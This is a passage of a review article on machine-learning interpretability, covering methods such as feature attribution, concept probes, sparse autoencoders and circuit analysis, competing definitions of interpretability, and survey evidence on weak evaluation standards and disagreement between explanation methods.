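# Common definitions and evaluation standards in machine-learning interpretability research

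## What do interpretability researchers try to explain, and with what methods?

Interpretability is the study of how and why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Many papers call the same work explainability, or explainable AI (XAI). The field exists because developers design the training process for a modern model but do not write its inner workings by hand. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the training data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand what the model has learned, and almost never do.

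An image classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a zebra, it returns the label "zebra". An explanation of that decision could identify the pixels that influenced it, name a concept such as stripes, trace the internal connections that produced the label, or state the reason in a sentence. Researchers have methods for all four kinds of explanation. They have tried them on different image networks, so the results below come from several models, though the zebra example recurs throughout.

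### A long calculation without labels

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns those numbers into a score for each class. The chain runs through layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A typical neuron computes

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers from the previous layer, and the w's are weights. Training sets the weights and b, which then stay fixed. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes from picture to picture. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Transformers, the newer kind of network in several of the studies below, have more complicated parts, but those parts also do arithmetic.

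Anyone who has the model can print every weight and every activation for the zebra photograph and follow the calculation to "zebra". That printout would be a complete and correct account of the decision, but it would explain nothing, because it would consist of millions of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers want a much shorter account that a person can use, and the difficulty is shortening it without making it false.

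The single neuron is the obvious starting point. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles based on the idea of studying InceptionV1, an image model with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects similar findings, including a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. If a neuron is active for both the zebra photograph and car radiators, its activity alone does little to explain why the label was "zebra".

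The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more things than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few of these directions are in use for any one picture, the overlaps do little harm. A concept such as "stripes" would then be a particular combination of activations across many neurons, each of which would also take part in many other combinations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each item its own.

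Researchers call such a pattern of activations a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict that a concept is present, and changing the feature should change the outputs related to that concept. Not everyone who uses the term requires both, and Sharkey and colleagues report that the field has no satisfying formal definition.

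### The main families of methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based methods appeared in 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts) in 19%, and feature attribution in 18%, with some papers counted more than once. By contrast, 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the team's small survey reported using feature attribution.

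**Feature attribution** scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. "Feature" here has an older meaning, an input such as a pixel. The simplest version computes a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, gradually turns an uninformative picture, often an all-black one, into the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the starting picture. The result is a heat map, which might highlight the zebra's flank. Because of the multiplication, a pixel that matches the starting picture scores zero however the network uses it. A black starting picture therefore gives zero to fully black pixels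 in the zebra's stripes, and a white one does the same to fully white pixels.

**Probes and concept methods** look inside a network for a property that a person chose in advance. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to explain a network's decisions. They fed a network photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". Their method, TCAV, measures how often a small change in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. In the image network GoogLeNet, "striped" scored higher than the other textures in every result that passed their statistical test. *FastCAV* (2025),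 which computes the direction faster, also found that "striped" influenced the zebra class. Unlike a heat map, which covers one picture, a TCAV score covers the whole class. A probe alone is weaker evidence than either because it shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) do without the list of concepts chosen in advance. An SAE is a second, small network that takes the activations from one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training minimises

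‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and f for the long list. S is a penalty on non-zero entries and λ sets its weight. The hope is that each entry will correspond to one recognisable thing, which researchers then name by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 entries, 32 times the number of activations it started from. On a photograph of a blue jay they found an entry that seemed to stand for blue feathers. When they turned it down, the predicted label changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The matching experiment for the zebra would be to find a stripes entry, turn it down and see whether the label became something like "horse".

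Changing an activation on purpose in this way is an intervention, and removing a component's contribution is an ablation. **Circuit analysis** uses interventions to find the components and connections that carry out one behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, did this in image transformers for every class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They treated each model as a graph whose nodes were attention heads, which move information between patches of the picture, and MLP blocks, which transform the information within each patch. For a class such as zebra, they used two versions of each photograph, the original and a copy with the animal painted out and the background filled in. They went through the connections one by one, replacing what each carried for the original with what it had carried for the edited copy, and dropped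 the connection if the zebra score barely fell. The remaining connections are the circuit. In ViT-B, a common image transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the model's accuracy on their class.

A circuit of that kind shows which connections matter but not what information they carry. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) tried to identify that information. They set one neuron to zero, measured how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer fell, and kept a link only where the drop was large and the two neurons also tended to activate for the same pictures. Starting from a photograph of a peacock, they followed a chain from neurons for broad blue tones, through blue scales and blue textured surfaces, to blue patterns on decorative objects. The names for these concepts still come from a person looking at example pictures.

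**Steering** uses the same interventions to control a model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes suppressing the features for Mars in a model that handles both pictures and text, and activating those for Earth instead. The output changed to match. Żukowska and colleagues steered against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to a picture so that the model reports the word instead of the object. Their intervention cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Steering random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, which is decent evidence that they had found something specific. Still, an intervention can work without anyone understanding the mechanism, and Barez and colleagues regard a successful intervention as a much weaker result than a precise account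 of that mechanism.

**Written explanations** put the reason into words. A common method for language models is to collect the passages that activate a feature most and have another language model summarise what they share. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) states that image models have no equivalent automatic labelling, which seems too strong, since Kwon and colleagues list several tools that attach meanings to the neurons of image models. Newer methods train a language model to answer questions about activations directly. Some researchers also count the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer as an explanation of that answer. For the zebra, a written explanation might be "The picture shows a horse-like animal with black and white stripes." The classifier cannot write this itself, so a person or another model has to, and the wording doesn't show whether they based it on careful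 experiments or only on a look at the photograph.

### Explaining a finished model or building a clearer one

All the methods described so far are "post hoc", meaning that they explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build a model that is interpretable by design. Small decision trees and linear models are the classic examples, because a person can read the whole decision rule. For images, one option is the concept bottleneck model. It would first score the photograph for concepts that people have specified, such as "striped", "four-legged" and "hooved", and then predict the class from those scores alone. A user who thought the "striped" score was wrong could correct it and see how the label changed.

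However, accuracy falls when the list omits something the task needs. Later versions let extra information through to recover the accuracy, but Barez and colleagues note that some of this information is uninterpretable, which partly defeats the purpose of the design. Another approach leaves the concepts unspecified and constrains the network's structure, for example by forcing most weights or activations to zero during training so that the parts are easier to distinguish. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to make activations interpretable in this way have produced networks that perform worse than ordinary ones, and superposition has reappeared.

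Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build many modern systems that way, including large language models. Kim and colleagues add that retraining is expensive for anyone who already has a model that works well. Most current research therefore explains models that have already been trained. A heat map or concept score is separate from the model it explains and may not match it, a problem decision trees don't have because their rules are the computation.

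### Which explanation is correct, and at which level?

Each of the four zebra explanations makes a claim that could turn out false.

| Level | Explanation of the label "zebra" | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The flank raised the zebra score most | Blanking an equal area of grass lowers the score just as much |
| Concept | The "striped" direction raises the zebra score | Removing that direction leaves the score as it was |
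| Circuit | A small share of the connections does the work | The model misses zebras when it has only those connections to rely on |
| Sentence | "A horse-like animal with stripes" | The model gives other labels to striped, horse-like animals |

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes such a failure in a small network trained to report whether a bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the right answer, and the network scored 100% on its test. TCAV still rated colour as a significant concept in two of the network's three layers. The activations contained information about colour, but the network did not use it. An analyst who did not already know that colour was irrelevant would have had little reason to doubt TCAV's result.

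Sometimes there may be no single correct explanation. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search on different photographs of the same class, the circuits overlapped by only 60 to 80%. They suspect that the model contains several partly overlapping routes to the same label, in which case a circuit would be one adequate explanation among several. The method could also be unstable, and the overlap alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

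Choosing a level is a different problem, because all four explanations could be true of the same decision. The heat map shows where the evidence is in the picture and the circuit shows how the network computes it, but neither names it. "Stripes" names the evidence but leaves out the computation. Even within one level, the answer depends on whether the question is about a whole class or a single image. Schrouff and colleagues combined integrated gradients with concept directions to score individual photographs. In three hand-picked examples, "striped" counted for more when the zebra was close to the camera and "horse" counted for more when it was far away, so "stripes" may summarize the class fairly but explain a photograph of a distant zebra poorly.

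Explanations written as sentences are the easiest level to read, but their meaning is the hardest to make precise. For example, Schrouff and colleagues tested a network on a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, and the network did not label it "zebra". Whether this refutes the explanation "a horse-like animal with stripes" depends on how many stripes the animal must have, which is unclear from the sentence.

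Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers start from the model's parts and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based work, they start from a human concept, such as stripes, and look for the parts that match it, so they can find only the concepts they think to look for. Stripes are a safe guess for a model that recognises zebras, but few people would have guessed that some image models, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

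## What does "interpretability" mean, and can it have one definition?

Researchers who trace circuits, look for concepts such as stripes, or draw heat maps all say they work on interpretability, and one common definition covers all of their work. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This excludes a printout of every weight and activation, which nobody could understand, but little else. The definition doesn't specify which human has to understand the explanation or require the explanation to be true.

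Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when a system's stated objective leaves out something that matters. People don't need it for machines that sort mail by postal code, because long use has shown that they work well enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain they are about a missile's position, but they can't do the same for a goal that nobody specified. Safety objectives are incomplete because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and fairness objectives are incomplete because people don't foresee every bias.

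*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The objective, predicting deaths accurately, left out the effect of treatment, and a good accuracy score would not have revealed the omission.

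### A property of the model or of the explanation?

Lipton found that authors used "interpretable" in at least two senses. One is transparency, meaning that a person understands how the model works. Another is post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map, which can be useful even if it doesn't make clear how the model works.

Lipton describes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves, for instance if they can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

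These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Even a weight that looks intuitive can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three forms of transparency and can only explain their decisions afterwards, perhaps by a different process from the one that produced them.

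In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin bases a recommendation on a similar distinction. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" only if people can understand it directly, and objects to using black boxes with explanations added afterwards when the stakes are high. By this definition, no heat map could make the zebra classifier interpretable. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate.

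Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that many models designed to be interpretable are only partly interpretable. Their examples include neural module networks, which answer a question by running a sequence of named steps, such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". A person can read the sequence, but each step is a neural network, and there is little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

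In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call a description interpretable if it is simple enough to understand, and complete if it is accurate, so that people can anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. An explainable system needs both. "Interpretable" is therefore a weaker term than "explainable" in their usage, whereas Rudin treats it as the stronger term and other authors treat the two as synonyms. A reader who sees "interpretable" in an abstract can't tell which claim the author is making.

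Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call a model interpretable at all. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as something a person does to one explanation in order to produce another that is easier to understand. In their view, an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. A full account of the arithmetic behind the label "zebra" would already explain the label, and interpretability research would turn that account into a usable one. This separates explaining a model's output from making the explanation understandable, but it gives no measure of how much easier to understand the new explanation has to be.

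### What counts as "mechanistic"?

The seemingly more precise term "mechanistic interpretability" also has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four in use, plus a stricter one that some researchers advocate. Whether a probe for "striped" in the zebra network counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on which meaning is used.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the probe count? |
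|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | A complete causal pathway from input to output | No |
| Narrow technical | Causal mechanisms at the level of internal representations | Not without causal evidence |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's activations or weights | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on who trained it |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

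The end-to-end sense excludes most of the field's early work, including one of its best-known findings, induction heads. These are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and help the model predict another "B". An end-to-end explanation would have to cover not only this component but also how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from the heads' output to the prediction.

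The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" come from the term's history. Chris Olah coined it in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish circuit analysis from the heat maps that dominated interpretability research on those models. Many researchers then moved to language models, where an older community was already using probes, studying neurons and intervening on activations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic" came to indicate which community a researcher belonged to, and some of the older community later adopted the label too.

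*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a strict technical definition of mechanistic explanations. They must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe the causal process from end to end, and be falsifiable. The paper distinguishes them from concept-based explanations, but in practice the two overlap. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified SAEs as a concept-based method in their survey, but suspect that many SAE papers describe their methods as mechanistic.

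### A formal test and its limits

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to replace such descriptions with a mathematical condition. They started from the informal idea that a model is interpretable if a person can predict its results. Let m be the model, h the person's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into human terms. The model is interpretable to that person if

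τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. Their example is a model that looks at pictures of digits:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
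| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that X₁ translates as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and Y as "is even". For the second picture, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person who hears "not a one, not red" concludes that the digit is a zero and also answers "even". The two answers agree, as they do for the other rows. But the table doesn't include a picture of a red digit one. If the model output 1 for that picture, its output would translate as "even" although one is odd, and the three successful checks would not have revealed the error.

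A guarantee therefore requires checking every possible input, which is impractical for images. A 10-by-10 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a short list of concepts instead of the pixels. This works if the concepts keep all the information in the picture that matters for the answer. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and one check covers every picture with the same combination. The hard part is then checking the step from pixels to concepts. Someone could confirm that the model says "zebra" whenever its "striped", "four-legged" and "hooved" scores are high without learning whether the "striped" score responds to stripes. The paper gives an example in which the model's concepts for "zero" and "one" have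 swapped meanings and the final answer is still correct.

There is a more basic problem. A person can predict the output of any classifier that is always right, simply by knowing the right answers. A perfect zebra classifier would pass the test whatever happened inside it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, accept that predicting a model's outputs is necessary but not enough. They add three conditions:

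- The model should discard information that is irrelevant to the task.
- Its concepts should mean what they mean to the user.
- Its structure should be one that the user can reason about.

To illustrate the condition on structure, they describe a model that favours "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because no weighted sum follows that pattern. A researcher who can also reason in nonlinear functions of such sums can. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

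Barbiero and colleagues' four conditions disqualify standard feature attribution, because it works on raw inputs and does not guarantee a compact summary of what matters. They also disqualify SAEs, as well as concept-based models that use an unconstrained neural network to get from concepts to answers. Even a decision tree fails if it operates on single pixels. This definition would exclude the family of methods that most of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey used. A definition can reasonably exclude popular methods, but this one seems more useful as a design target for new models than as a description of what the field studies.

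### Missing definitions and claims that are hard to refute

Moshkovitz and colleagues find definitions missing at three levels. At the most general level, researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is or how it depends on who receives it. At a more specific level, particular types of explanation lack definitions. For example, no formal standard specifies what a feature attribution should measure, which is partly why competing heat maps can disagree without either being wrong.

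The most technical gap concerns free parameters, the settings a user chooses before running a method. LIME, a popular attribution method, makes altered copies of an input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple linear model to them. The user must decide how much the copies can differ from the original, but the method doesn't specify what that choice means for the explanation. SAEs have the same problem. A larger penalty on non-zero entries gives a sparser list, but no definition of "one recognisable thing" determines how sparse the list should be.

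Claims that use undefined words are also hard to refute. Suppose a researcher reports that an SAE entry represents the concept "striped", and a critic finds that it also responds to barcodes and radiator grilles. The critic can call these counterexamples, but the researcher can answer that barcodes are striped, or that the concept was really "parallel bands". Unless someone fixed the meaning of "striped" beforehand, the researcher can give either reply whatever the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite extracting "human-understandable concepts", without defining "concept", as a common example of an imprecise goal. Their checklist has authors check whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim.

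Researchers also disagree about what counts as a "feature", because only some require that changing a feature should change the output. The network that judged coloured bars had a colour feature only by the looser standard, which doesn't include this requirement.

Barbiero and colleagues formally define a concept using a fixed set of objects and a fixed set of descriptions. A concept is a pair of sets, T and M, where M contains exactly the objects that fit every description in T, and T contains exactly the descriptions that fit every object in M. This makes the dispute over barcodes easier to settle, because someone has to decide in advance whether barcodes belong in M.

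Whether a description counts as a concept also depends on the chosen objects. If zebras are the only striped things in the set, every object that fits "striped" also fits "zebra" and "hooved". "Striped" on its own is then not a concept, because T has to include the other two descriptions. A test of whether a network has learned "striped" therefore needs striped things that are not zebras, such as shirts and barcodes.

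### Is a general definition possible, or even worth having?

Murphy maintains in a 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. According to a 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues, the reason is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. A doctor and an engineer may need different things from the same model, so on this view no single formula would suit both. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a universal definition can include the user as a variable. In the equation for inference equivariance, that variable is h, the person's way of reasoning.

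This reply succeeds on a narrow reading of Murphy's claim. One formula can apply to every user, just as one formula for speed applies to every car. But their framework takes the description of the user as given, and producing that description is the difficult part. Nobody has a mathematical description of how a radiologist reasons about a scan. Two teams could adopt the same formula, describe the radiologist differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Murphy's claim could still be too strong, since "never" is hard to establish, but the field does not yet have a shared definition if the formula leaves its most important term unspecified.

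The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal at all. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises part of her argument, which is that the word does not distinguish between different things people might want to understand, especially the causes of an output and its justification. People asked why they gave an answer do not describe how their neurons fired. Similarly, a circuit diagram could correctly describe what caused a loan refusal without giving any reason why the refusal was fair.

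She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or reliability, and that they should pursue those goals directly and consider every means of reaching them. Doshi-Velez and Kim lend this some support when they note that research on fairness and privacy flourished once people had formalised their criteria, without any need for interpretability. Lipton makes the related point that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust whether or not it is interpretable.

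Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's case for other solutions compelling but deny that it justifies giving up on a definition, especially while people keep confusing the terms. Madsen and colleagues answer the more practical point by arguing that a fairness metric measures only attributes that someone has thought of and can lawfully collect. They cite a hospital that accepted only applicants with programming experience for a job typing patient data into a computer, and a clerk's job for which applicants were rejected if they did not mention polishing floors. No standard fairness metric covers either case. However, both cases came from investigations of hiring practices, so they are better evidence that unforeseen biases exist than that interpretability methods would find them.

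Krishnan's argument is strongest when people can fully state and measure their goal. It is weaker when they can't, which is when Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanations are needed, and it barely applies to scientists whose goal is to understand the model. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### One definition for each purpose

A middle position gives up on a single definition but keeps the demand for precision. Lipton recommended it in 2016, and Moshkovitz and colleagues renew the call. Authors should specify what they are explaining, to whom and for what purpose, though not necessarily in mathematics. Their best example is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's output. In symbols, for a model f, an input x and a desired output y, the explanation is the x′ that

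minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y

where d measures the size of the change.

A hypothetical lender's model approves a loan when income minus twice the applicant's debt is at least $20,000. An applicant with $40,000 in income and $15,000 in debt scores $10,000, so the model refuses the loan. Paying off $5,000 of debt or earning $10,000 more would reverse the decision. If d counts the dollars that have to change, the explanation is the smaller change, paying off $5,000. Anyone can test this explanation by running the model on the altered application and searching for a smaller change that also reverses the decision.

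d is a free parameter, but unlike the settings of LIME or an SAE, it has a clear meaning here. It represents how hard each change is, so people can argue about which d to use. If the lender decided that cutting debt by a dollar was three times as hard as earning an extra dollar, the answer would switch to "earn $10,000 more".

Because the definition was precise, researchers could also see its shortcomings. A counterfactual can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the applicant, for example if it requires a different age or race. Researchers responded by restricting the search to changes that a person can make. But a counterfactual that changes only race could be valuable to an auditor, who would learn that race alone had reversed the decision. Applicants and auditors therefore need different constraints, which supports defining explanations by purpose.

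Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations because they cannot fully state their goals. This example suggests that people can still define those explanations precisely. The auditor can search for counterfactuals without a complete definition of fairness, because the formula defines only what counts as an explanation, and a person judges fairness.

The loan example works because income and debt already mean something to the applicant, whereas pixels do not. Gilpin and colleagues describe techniques that can change an image network's label to any other by altering the picture imperceptibly. If d is measured in pixels, such a change to the zebra photograph could satisfy the formula exactly, but a person would see no difference between the two pictures. A helpful counterfactual would have to change something people recognise, for example by removing the stripes. That requires a way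 to measure changes in concepts, and therefore an agreed account of what a concept is.

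## How far does the research lack common standards, and what has that cost?

Missing definitions would matter less if researchers tested their explanations in similar ways. To see what papers do, Moshkovitz and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers in their survey. Some of the results, averaged over the conferences, were:

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
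|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Compare its work with existing methods | 74% |
| Test faithfulness, or how accurately explanations reflect the model | 56% |
| Propose a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

These figures describe what papers claim, not whether the claims are correct. The 56% also doesn't show that researchers use the same test, because tests of faithfulness measure different things and a method can pass one and fail another.

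Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 random answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most where "yes" answers are rare. If the language model wrongly marked "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would count user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. The 11% figure therefore shows little more than that few papers had user studies, but errors of this size could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

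The share of papers with user studies is also calculated from all the papers, including those that study a model's internals and aren't presented as useful to people. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that are presented as useful to people, but their figures don't separate the two groups.

For an earlier review, people read 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*). One in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that looked reasonable. Readers can't tell from such examples whether the explanation or the model is wrong. If a heat map for the zebra photograph highlights the grass, the method may have failed, or the classifier may rely on grass.

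*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers a much wider literature. A keyword search found 237 relevant explainability papers that mentioned human participants, and 54% of those reported an evaluation with people. That 54% amounts to 0.7% of all the explainability papers, which implies a total of roughly 18,000.

| Count | Papers | Share with a user study |
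|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | Roughly 18,000 found by keyword | 0.7% |

In each count, most papers have no user study. The counts are not evidence of a decline over time, because they cover different kinds of papers and the keyword search would miss any user study that a paper described in other words.

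### Helpful explanations that nobody checked

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people about a recent project. They set aside nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design, which left 34. Of these, 15 (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

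At least seven people must have said both that the explanations helped and that they didn't know how to check them. An unchecked explanation can still give someone a useful idea, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were correct.

Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 44% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 29% to 61%. They were not a random sample, about 71% of them worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that the problem exists among people who use these methods, but not how common it is in industry or medicine.

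### The disagreement problem

People who can't check an explanation might compare several methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 22 said they almost always did this. But 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed about the same prediction. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether the applicant's bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

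Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. The simplest compares the k most important features in two explanations, A and B:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

One study applied six attribution methods to eight kinds of model, using four datasets, and found that the methods frequently disagreed. One of its measures was the fraction of top features that two explanations share, so explanations with three of their top five features in common score 0.6. Other measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the comparison on one of the four datasets, COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and again found disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median rank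 correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The team warns that this could lead someone to deploy a biased model, although the study did not measure whether it had.

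### Do different methods serve different purposes?

Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that the variety of methods may reflect legitimate differences between tasks. If so, two explanations that look contradictory could both be right. For example, the hypothetical lender's model from the previous section scores applicants by income minus twice their debt, and the applicant has $40,000 in income and $15,000 in debt.

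| Method | Income | Debt | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −2 | Debt |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero income and debt | +40,000 | −30,000 | Income, in the applicant's favour |
| Integrated gradients, starting from an applicant with $50,000 in income and $12,000 in debt | −10,000 | −6,000 | Income, against the applicant |

Every row is correct. The gradient measures the effect of one more dollar, while the other two rows compare the applicant with someone else. Choosing a different person for the comparison reverses the sign for income, much as the sign for bankruptcy differed in the interviewee's example.

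*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the most common reports of disagreement compare methods that compute different quantities. It proposes that researchers first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. They should then compare the methods' starting points and how they treat missing features, and measure how much of the difference comes from approximation. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. The paper also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of intuitive ones, so a common standard could not pick one best method for everyone.

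This is a good reply to the charge that the methods contradict each other, but a weaker defence of how people use them. Nearly all of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees knew that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, but they still expected the rankings to match. In the loan example even the rankings differ, and a user who sees only a ranked list can't tell why. A standard way to report what each method computes would help without reducing the variety of methods.

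It is also unclear how often people choose a method to suit their purpose. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. The reported answers don't include fit with the purpose.

### Two explanations of the same small network

Two teams asked the same question about the same kind of network and disagreed about the answer, so differences of purpose can't explain their dispute. Each network learned to take two shuffles of five cards and identify the single shuffle that has the same result as doing the first and then the second. There are 120 possible shuffles, so a computer can check all 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call these shuffles, with the rule for combining them, a group, and they understand this one very well. The networks had one hidden layer and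 almost always gave the right answer.

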